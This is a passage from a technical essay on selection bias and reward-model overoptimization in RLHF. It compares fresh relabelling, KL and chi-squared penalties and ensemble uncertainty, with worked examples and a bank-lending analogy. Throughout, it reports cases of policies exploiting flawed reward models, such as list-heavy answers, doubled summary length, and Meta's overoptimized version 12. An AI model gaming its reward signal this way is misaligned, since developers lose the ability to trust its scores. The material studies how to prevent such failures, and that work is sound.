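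They estimate that, on an average loan of $375 where the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes, better training is worth $2.97 and better evaluation $29.27. The gain from better evaluation comes from choosing a more profitable acceptance rate. The $29.27 estimate may be too high, since it equals 7.8% of the loan, while the largest gain they report elsewhere is 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 per loan. Even $21 is about seven times the gain from better training.

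The warning about testing applies directly to reward models, but this remedy doesn't. If a developer draws the missing choices from the straight line's own predicted probabilities, the measured agreement between the line and the choices will be about 71%, wherever the policy has moved. The true figure is about 28% when the policy reaches 4. A bank's old scores work better because they at least reflect that rejected applicants are riskier. An older reward model trained on the same comparisons would probably share the new one's mistakes.

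Monedo could check its estimates only because it had approved 1,967 loans at random. Under Kozodoi and colleagues' profit formula, a $375 loan with a 66% chance of going bad loses about $80 on average, so 1,967 such loans would lose nearly $160,000. A developer can get equivalent data by paying people to compare a random sample of the new policy's responses.

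## Does labelling the new policy's outputs remove the bias?

Instead of correcting old labels, a developer can pay people to compare the new policy's responses, then retrain the reward model and the policy, and repeat. Practitioners call this iterated RLHF. It addresses the cause of the selection bias because the labels now cover the kinds of responses the new policy produces.

In the one-feature example, a few fresh labels give a more accurate slope than many old ones. When the policy's mean has reached 2, where the true reward peaks, the typical error in the slope is 0.41 with 10,000 old labels and full importance weights. With 100 labels on the new policy's own responses, it is 0.13.

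But the new line is the best one only until the policy moves again. Training on the line fitted at a mean of $m$, whose slope is $1 - m/2$, with the KL penalty measured from the same policy, moves the mean to

$$m_{\text{next}} = m + \frac{1 - m/2}{\beta}$$

The table follows the mean over four rounds, starting from 0, with unlimited fresh labels in each round.

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
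|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | −2.5 | 8.75 | −8.1 |

With a coefficient above 0.25, the policy settles at the peak. At 0.25 it jumps between 0 and 4 forever, and below 0.25 each jump overshoots by more than the last. So even perfect labels in every round don't guarantee a good policy if each round moves it too far.

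### From continuous collection to batches

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected labels continuously during reinforcement learning, so that the reward model was trained on the policy's outputs as the policy changed. This was important for summarization but not for simpler writing-style tasks. They found continuous collection hard to manage and recommended collecting labels in batches.

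Anthropic labelled the new policy's outputs when training an early chat assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added these comparisons to the old ones, and retrained the reward model and the policy. One worry was that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so its outputs would form a narrow dataset. They partly addressed this by collecting responses from several versions of the policy at once.

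According to Lambert, Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 (2023) in 14 stages. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) says the Anthropic and Llama 2 projects showed that repeated collection improves models significantly, but notes that outsiders don't have full access to the data or training details.

That is still largely the case. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that nobody outside the labs knows how the latest models balance human and AI labels. Lambert adds that teams expect to throw out more of the early batches because of quality problems, and that data that doesn't fit a team's training pipeline often goes stale. A team new to the work may spend the last weeks of a contract paying for comparisons of responses from models it has little confidence in.

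### Fifteen versions at Meta

The most detailed recent account comes from Meta, which lets users create and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. After each version, Meta collected new comparisons from annotators, retrained the reward model on old and new data together, and trained the next version. It tested the eight versions released after the July 2024 public launch on randomly chosen users, and seven increased engagement.

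Their records show how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. Each row of this table is a reward model trained on all data up to a certain date, and each column gives the percentage of pairs it ranked correctly in one batch.

| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
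| November 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

A reward model was right 56% to 62% of the time on batches collected after its training data, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch to between 72% and 74%, with almost no loss on earlier ones. For comparisons made during live conversations, accuracy on later batches was only 50% to 55%.

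The drop can't all be attributed to changes in the policy, because each batch also brought new prompts, and some responses came from a pool of several models or from rewriting. Still, in this product, reward models trained on old labels did poorly on new data, and training on new labels restored the lost accuracy.

They did not prevent overoptimization. The reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. In the test on users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, had scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The threshold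 rests mainly on one failure, but the one-feature example also supports limiting how far the policy moves between batches of labels.

They also found that prompts go out of date. Training on prompts from conversations with the latest version, rather than older versions, increased the depth of engagement by 10.6%. In a long conversation, the prompt includes the model's own earlier replies, so a new policy changes the prompts as well as the responses. Ackermann and colleagues don't account for this in their importance weights, because they assume that both policies answer the same prompts.

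### Four rounds against a gold reward model

Meta's product changed in many ways between versions, so its results can't isolate the effect of relabelling. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a controlled experiment. The policy was a fine-tuned Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset of instructions.

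In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. The team trained a new reward model from the same initial network and then trained a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.0001, so the policies moved far enough to overoptimize. Every 300 steps, the team measured the gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and one with four.

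They compared three ways to assemble the reward model's training data. In all three, each round's policy started again from the original fine-tuned model.

| Training data | Pairs in round 4 | Gold score in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest round's pairs | 1,000 | Stays positive even far from the starting policy |
| An equal sample from every round | 1,000 | Stays positive, slightly better than the latest pairs alone |
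| All pairs from every round | 4,000 | Highest, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

In round 1, by contrast, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. Averaging the scores or the parameters of successive small reward models did no better than using the latest one. With the larger reward models, some combinations did almost as well as training on all the pairs.

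Restarting the policy mattered as much as the data. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, using the equal sample of pairs, the policy overoptimized again in round 2 and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4. They attribute this to the loss of variety in its answers. Starting each round from a blend of the last policy's parameters and its initial parameters led to steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimized most still did not recover.

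Ackermann and colleagues got good results by continuing from a recent policy, but the policy here had already overoptimized by the end of round 1. A new reward model can correctly give low scores to bad responses, but if the policy rarely produces anything else, training has few good responses to reinforce.

Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained after four. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough. This is expected when each reward model learns from the previous policy's outputs and then scores the next policy's, so selection bias may still cause part of the remaining overoptimization.

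### Moving the labels or adding more

The best method in this experiment had four times as many labels in round 4 as in round 1. Gao and colleagues had already found that more training data reduces overoptimization, even when all of it comes from the starting policy. Wolf and colleagues mention that finding as an explanation for the advantage of keeping all the pairs. They didn't train a reward model on 4,000 pairs from the starting policy, which would have shown how much of the advantage comes from quantity alone.

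Their other results do separate the two effects. Training on only the latest pairs used 1,000 labels in round 4, as many as in round 1, and the policy started from the same point both times. The main difference was which policy had written the labelled responses, and this was enough to prevent the collapse, though this setting had only four seeds. Training on the latest pairs worked even though the restarted policy at first writes responses unlike those in the pairs. In the one-feature example, the line fitted at 4 has a negative slope, so a policy restarted from 0 with $\beta = 0.25$ would move to −4. The reward models in the experiments evidently extrapolated back towards the starting policy much better than a straight line would.

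Bai and colleagues ran a similar test with human labels. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from models without RLHF. They trained a second on the same number of comparisons, split equally among comparisons from the first dataset, comparisons of responses that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons of responses from RLHF policies. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, with the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second. The reinforcement learning prompts also differed, because they came from each reward model's own dataset, so the gain may not be due to the responses alone.

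In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind made a cleaner comparison. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 labels from a simulated rater, a much larger reward model fitted to real human choices. The rater sampled its choices from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its labels were noisy, as people's are. In one arm, every labelled response came from the starting policy. In the other, the team retrained the policy and its reward model from scratch after every 25,600 labels and collected the next labels on the new policy's responses. Training was otherwise the same, and the second arm's policy did much better at equal numbers of labels.

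Researchers use "online" in two senses, so some comparisons of online and offline training don't test whether new labels remove the bias. "Online" can mean collecting new labels on the current policy's responses, or only training the policy on its own responses, scored by an old reward model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) found that online training beat offline training at the same KL divergence on four datasets, but both methods relied on the same old labels. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) proves that online methods need less coverage than methods such as DPO, because samples from the current policy let them control its KL divergence. The reward model in that analysis also learns from a fixed dataset.

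Tang, Guo and colleagues found that the proxy model's accuracy on the policy's responses fell as online training went on. They also had a gold model label different sets of response pairs to the same prompts, and used each set to train policies directly, without a reward model. Pairs written by a strong, fully trained policy barely improved the starting policy, while pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better. The labelled responses therefore need to be close to what the policy being trained would produce, and those from a better policy are not generally more useful.

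Mixing old and new data may be safest. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) reports that a reward model updated on a mixture produced better policies than one updated on either alone. The paper's labels came from models, not people, but the result agrees with the small advantage of the equal sample over the latest pairs.

### Labelling what the policy rarely writes

Labelling the current policy's responses still leaves out the kinds of responses it seldom writes. A bank can address a similar problem by approving some applicants at random, as Monedo did. In RLHF, the equivalent is deliberate exploration, or labelling responses that the policy would rarely choose.

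Asghari and colleagues implemented a partial version of this. For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses. The reward model includes 100 small additional networks, trained on the same labels from different random starting values, so their predictions tend to match where labels are plentiful and differ elsewhere. The algorithm sends the rater the pair of responses for which the networks' predictions of the rater's choice differ most. It updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, it selected "positive" and "Neutral." rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because a rater's choice between the first two is more informative.

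This algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance reached with 200,000 labels on the starting policy's responses alone. Exploration is only one source of this tenfold reduction. The algorithm also updates the policy continuously and includes a small change to the training signal, without which performance eventually collapsed. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this extrapolates the older method to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as they tested.

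The method would also be harder to run with human labellers. At 64 labels per update, collecting 20,000 labels means waiting for answers more than 300 times, whereas the contracts Lambert describes deliver data once a week. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists frequent human feedback, real-time model updates and continuous deployment as the practical difficulties of online exploration.

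This kind of exploration is limited to responses the policy writes. Suppose a type of response makes up one in 10,000 of the policy's outputs. Over 20,000 prompts, two random responses per prompt would include about four examples to label. Generating 16 responses per prompt would produce about 32, and the algorithm could send most of them to the rater. But a type that makes up one in 10 million would probably not appear. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) calls sampling from the current policy "passive exploration", argues that it is unlikely to produce, say, a novel and correct proof by chance, and proposes encouraging the policy itself to produce new kinds of responses.

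Choosing pairs by disagreement is also a form of selection. The choice depends only on the text, so the labels are still missing at random, but contested pairs are overrepresented. A misspecified reward model would fit those pairs and lose some accuracy on ordinary ones.

### When retraining settles on the wrong model

Without exploration, retraining can make an early mistake permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies systems that retrain repeatedly when each model determines which labels its successor will learn from. It gives a very small example, which can be illustrated with a bank.

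Suppose a bank has two types of applicants, A and B, and all of them would repay. Type A makes up 90% of applicants and has the feature $x = -1$, while type B has $x = 1$. The bank predicts a repayment probability of $\sigma(\theta x)$, where $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 3, and it accepts applicants with a probability of at least 50%. This model is misspecified, because it can't give both types a high probability. If the bank had everyone's labels, the best choice would be $\theta = 0$, and it would accept everyone.

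If the bank starts with any $\theta$ above 0, it accepts only type B. All of them repay, so retraining raises $\theta$ to 3. The bank now estimates that type A has a 5% chance of repaying. It never lends to type A, so more rounds or more applicants won't produce the data that could correct this estimate.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose replacing each missing label with a range of possible repayment probabilities and training the model for roughly the worst case in that range. The ranges depend on how much repayment probability can differ between similar applicants. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds, the resulting model was closer than the alternatives to one trained on full labels. However, data on accepted applicants can't show how much repayment probability differs between similar rejected ones, so the team also tested an estimate from a small group accepted at random. The method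 would be hard to apply to text, because changing one word can ruin an answer.

Reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference in their simulation, but keeping all the pairs helped most in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. Old data helps only if it covers cases that the new data lacks. Pairs from a language model's starting policy do that, but a bank's earlier loans may have gone to much the same kinds of applicants as its latest ones.

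A language model samples its responses instead of applying a fixed cutoff, so it rarely excludes any type of response completely. The effect can still be similar when the reward model underrates a type, because the policy almost stops writing it and labellers then see few examples that could correct the mistake. Overrating is easier to correct, because the policy writes the overrated type more often and the next reward model can learn from labels on those responses.

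Suppose a good style of answer makes up one in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses. Among 1,000 labelled pairs, it appears about twice. If it happens to lose both times and the reward model underrates it by 3 points, training with $\beta = 0.3$ reduces its share to about one in 22 million. Labellers who are shown only the new policy's outputs will almost certainly never see it again.

A developer can guard against this by including some pairs from the starting policy or from other models in every round. The only added expense is labelling, because labellers can judge a bad answer without any user receiving it, whereas a bank that makes random loans can lose the money it lends.

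## Does penalising unfamiliar outputs work as well?

New labels cost money and take weeks to arrive. A developer can instead leave the reward model unchanged and penalise the policy for writing responses whose scores may be wrong. The penalty can depend on how far the policy has moved from the old one, or on how uncertain the score of a particular response is. Researchers call this approach pessimism, because it treats an unfamiliar response as probably worse than its score.

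### A price on distance

The KL penalty is the usual form of pessimism. In the one-feature example, where the true reward is $x - x^2/4$, a coefficient of 0.5 stops the policy at that reward's peak because the penalty equals the straight line's overestimate.

But 0.5 is right only for this curve. If the true reward were $x - x^2/8$, the fitted line would have the same slope, but the peak would be at 4 and the right coefficient would be 0.25. A developer can't tell from the fitted line which curve is the true one, so they would have to train policies with several coefficients and still pay people to judge the results.

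The penalty also measures distance from the starting policy, which may not have written the labelled responses. In that case, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), the penalty doesn't correct the mismatch that exists before training begins. Tang and colleagues note that training code often clips each log ratio, because rare extreme values can destabilise training. With a limit of 5 nats, a response that the new policy writes a million times as often as the starting policy gets the same penalty as one it writes 150 times as often.

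### When a few errors are enormous

KL divergence is an average over responses, so a policy can drastically change a small share of its responses and still have a low KL divergence. A reward model's errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that with such errors, policies can reach arbitrarily high average scores within any KL limit, however small.

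Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a response by more than $t$ points is $1/t^3$. Take a policy that copies the old one 99% of the time and otherwise writes responses overrated by more than 1,000 points. Its average score rises by at least 10 points, yet its KL divergence from the old policy is only 0.15 nats. Replacing just 0.01% of the old policy's responses with ones overrated by more than 100,000 points also raises the average score by at least 10 points, with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. The average true reward hardly changes in either case, because almost all the responses are the same. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.15 nats could raise the average error by at most 0.55 points.

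Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. Without independence, light tails still rule out the extreme failure but not ordinary overoptimization. In the one-feature example, the errors are light-tailed but depend on the same feature as quality, and the true reward still falls once the policy passes 2.

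The reward models they measured mostly appear to have light tails. Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. A smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B gave roughly normal scores to 30,000 random token sequences, although Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. The team also searched for sequences with very high scores. The best scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

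These measurements cover scores, not errors, and only two fairly small models. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but don't prove them.

### A steeper price for low coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak and propose a penalty based on the $\chi^2$ divergence. In its simplest form, the objective deducts $\beta$ times the probability ratio itself, not its logarithm:

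$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A response that the new policy writes a thousand times as often as the old one now loses $1{,}000\beta$ instead of $6.9\beta$. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability of

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\left(0,\;\frac{r_\theta(x,y)-z(x)}{2\beta}\right)$$

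where $z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Probability therefore grows in proportion to the score, not exponentially. In the earlier example of a type of response that makes up one in 10,000 outputs and that the reward model overrates by 3 points, the KL-penalised policy with $\beta = 0.3$ wrote that type 69% of the time. With the $\chi^2$ penalty and the same coefficient, the share is 0.06%.

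This penalty also stops policies from exploiting heavy tails. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 100,000, and the one with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats has a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 10 million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for the Rényi divergences, a family closely related to $\chi^2$, when the tails are somewhat lighter than $1/t^3$.

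The choice of $\chi^2$ follows from the coverage bounds. If $\epsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on the old policy's responses, the model can overrate the new policy by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. The penalty, $\beta(1+\chi^2)$, grows faster, so the overestimate can exceed it by at most $\epsilon^2/(4\beta)$, however far the policy moves. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that limit is 0.05 points. Huang and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that, with enough labels, their policy does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the old one covers well. The proof assumes that the reward model isn't misspecified.

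They illustrate the difference with four possible answers to one prompt. In a version with specific numbers, the old policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, 50% of the time and a worthless answer 49% of the time. It gives each of two rare answers 0.5% of the time, and one of these is worth 1 and the other 0. A set of 100 labelled pairs has about a 13% chance of containing neither rare answer, and the reward model may then score the worthless rare answer at 1. The table shows what happens if it does.

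| Policy | Safe answer | Overrated answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, best possible $\beta$ | 83% | 8% | 0.42 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 98% | 2% | 0.49 |

If the reward model had been right, however, the KL policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would have scored 0.80 and the $\chi^2$ policy only 0.51. When the reward model is equally likely to be right or wrong, both policies average 0.50. Here the $\chi^2$ penalty protects against the bad outcome without improving the average.

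Huang and colleagues tested the idea by changing one line of DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, and called the result χPO. The table shows the percentage of a Pythia 1B policy's summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a baseline, averaged over three seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
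| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The best χPO and DPO results are within the margin of error of each other, but a badly chosen setting harms χPO much less. This is partly because the same $\beta$ restrains the policy more under χPO, so comparing the two methods at equal $\beta$ isn't fair.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found that the extra caution can limit gains in accuracy. They generated up to 1,024 responses to each mathematics or multiple-choice question and used a reward model to choose among them. Picking the highest-scoring response raised accuracy at first and then lowered it as the number of responses grew. Choosing with the $\chi^2$ formula avoided the decline, but accuracy stopped improving early. A method that adjusts the penalty to the distribution of scores for each prompt also avoided the decline and reached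 higher accuracy than the $\chi^2$ formula. Hsu and colleagues call some of these distributions heavy-tailed, meaning that many responses score close to the maximum, not that a few have enormous errors.

### Subtracting an uncertainty estimate

Penalties on probability ratios lower the scores of two equally unfamiliar responses by the same amount, even if the reward model's score is accurate for one and little more than a guess for the other. A lower-bound score is meant to distinguish them by replacing the score $r$ with $r - k\,u$, where $u$ estimates the uncertainty of that score and $k$ sets how heavily uncertainty is penalised. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods of estimating $u$, the most common is to train an ensemble of reward models and measure how much their scores differ.

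Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, later showed that all three are limits or approximations of one formula for the scores $r_1, \dots, r_m$:

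$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

This approaches the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum when $\beta$ is very small. If the scores are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, it equals the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

If the scores of some type of response contain normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, a KL-penalised policy will on average write that type $e^{\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$ times as often as equally good responses with exact scores. Deducting $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ from its scores cancels this advantage. In the earlier example with 1,000 familiar responses and ten with much noisier scores, one of the ten ranked first 99 times in 100. With $\beta = 0.25$, the deduction reduces that to about one time in ten.

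Penalising uncertainty this way requires a good estimate of $\sigma^2$, and Hahami and colleagues calculate that an estimate from five ensemble members is typically off by 71%. They also show that a different starting assumption leads to the same formula with the opposite sign, which rewards uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues likewise favoured uncertain responses, using disagreement to choose which ones to label. Disagreement is a good reason to show a response to a labeller, or to avoid the response if no labeller is available.

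Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a setup similar to Gao and colleagues'. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold reward model had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some runs, the team reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

With best-of-$n$ sampling and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. When labels were noisy, optimizing the mean of the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimization, but using the minimum or penalizing variance did not. With PPO, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty stopped overoptimization alone, but each did when combined with a KL penalty with a coefficient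 of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and its policy ended with a considerably lower gold score.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, again varying the seed. All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs were used to pick the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

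Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked best. On summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen response above the starting policy's 90% of the time when the ensemble's members came from five pretraining runs, 87.3% when they all came from one, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used instead. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as more cautious ways of combining them.

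None of the ensembles eliminated reward hacking. When the team trained a chat policy against an ensemble, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the labelled responses had them. Summaries doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. In each case, all the ensemble members gave high scores to the same exaggerated pattern, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

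In the one-feature example, five straight lines fitted to separate samples of 10,000 noisy labels would typically differ by about 0.05 at $x = 4$, where all of them overrate the response by 3.75. If they were fitted to the same sample, as the reward models in both studies were, they would be identical. Flexible models do tend to disagree in regions with few labels. Disagreement can therefore reveal a shortage of labels, but it is a poor guide to misspecification.

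More elaborate statistics can't solve this, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Add any amount to a response's true quality and subtract the same amount from every member's error, and all the scores stay the same. The scores alone therefore can't reveal a shared error. If the errors of $J$ equally accurate members have an average correlation of $\rho$, the ensemble is worth

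$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent members. In one of their tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8.

In another test, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, while using the minimum score or the uncertainty penalty gave 13 each. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so this test could easily miss a small effect. Still, the result is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit comes from averaging, which makes the score more accurate without making it pessimistic.

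Other recent methods don't need an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one reward model to predict a range of scores and calibrates the width of that range on held-out data. Such calibration normally holds for outputs similar to those in the held-out data. If that data comes from the old policy, the ranges may be too narrow for the new policy's outputs, where the developer most needs them to be accurate.

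### Why a rule that failed in lending can help here

Treating every unfamiliar response as bad is like labelling every rejected loan applicant as a defaulter, which produced the worst scorecard in the Spanish lending data. But the scorecard was trained on those labels, whereas a penalty in RLHF doesn't change the reward model, only which responses the policy favours.

Good cases are also likely to be much rarer among unfamiliar responses than among rejected loan applicants. Perhaps a fifth of the rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose a scorecard gives high scores to 90% of good cases and 1% of bad ones. Then 96% of the rejected applicants with high scores would be good, and a bank that turned them all away would lose many profitable loans. The space of possible responses is far larger, and most of them are poor. If one unfamiliar response in 1,000 is good, a reward model with the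 same accuracy would be right about only 8% of the unfamiliar responses it scores highly. An optimizer that searches for high scores will therefore mostly find poor responses. The policy can also fall back on a familiar answer to the same prompt, whereas a bank that turns away a good applicant loses that customer's business.

A penalty on distance from the old policy lowers the scores of good unfamiliar responses as much as bad ones. A correct proof the old policy would almost never have written gets the same penalty as equally rare nonsense. Uncertainty estimates can distinguish the two only if the reward model has learned something that applies to one and not the other. A penalty also makes good unfamiliar responses rarer in the next batch of labelled responses.

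Unlike a penalty, fresh labels can show which unfamiliar responses are good. But a developer who buys labels still needs a penalty to keep the policy from moving too far between batches of labels. None of these experiments compares a penalty with spending the same effort on new labels.

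## How much overoptimization does the bias explain?

Reweighting, fresh labels and penalties have each reduced overoptimization in at least one experiment, but their success doesn't show what caused it. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues attributed their reward model's imperfections to its limited capacity and to its training data, a small number of comparisons covering a narrow range of summaries. Of these factors, only the narrow range is a matter of selection. Lambert still calls it an open research question which kinds of error produce the failures.

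### Defining the share

Suppose a developer trains a new policy and then freezes it. The gap is the amount by which the reward model's scores overstate the policy's improvement in quality over the starting policy. Selection accounts for the part of the gap that would disappear if the developer retrained the reward model on the same number of labels, of the same quality, but for the new policy's outputs.

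The number and quality of the labels must both stay the same, because extra labels help wherever they come from and people may judge the new outputs less accurately than the old ones.

Retraining on any fresh labels would also remove some of the gap, because a new reward model makes different chance errors. A fair test therefore retrains two reward models on equal numbers of fresh labels, one for the old policy's outputs and one for the new policy's, and compares them.

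Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so the fresh labels should include pairs that compare a new response with an old one. In the one-feature example, where the true reward is $x - x^2/4$, a policy with a mean of 2 has a true gain of 1 point, but the straight line predicts a gain of 2. A line fitted only to pairs of new responses is flat and predicts no gain. A line fitted to mixed pairs has a slope of 0.5 and predicts the correct gain of 1 point.

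Shares defined this way can add up to more than 100%. When the policy's mean reaches 4, the straight line predicts a gain of 4 points, but the true gain is zero. Mixed pairs would remove this whole gap, and a reward model with a squared term would remove nearly all of it using 10,000 of the old labels. Selection and limited capacity each explain almost all of the gap because it required both. Any figure for selection's share therefore applies only to a particular reward model size and number of labels.

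### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurements of overoptimization, using proxy reward models trained on up to 90,000 gold-labelled pairs from the starting policy. They optimized against each proxy with best-of-$n$ sampling and with reinforcement learning using PPO, usually without a KL penalty. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

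In both cases the gold score followed a simple curve in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting policy scores zero, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its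 slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same score, so KL distances aren't comparable between the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked much more alike.

The one-feature example follows the best-of-$n$ formula exactly. Its KL divergence is half the square of the policy's mean, so the true gain is $d(\sqrt{2} - d/2)$, with $\alpha = \sqrt{2}$ and $\beta = 1/2$. The gain in score is $\sqrt{2}\,d$, which is linear with the same initial slope, so the $\beta$ term accounts for the entire gap between the two gains.

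Random scoring errors have a different effect. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the true gain is a fixed proportion of the gain in score:

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

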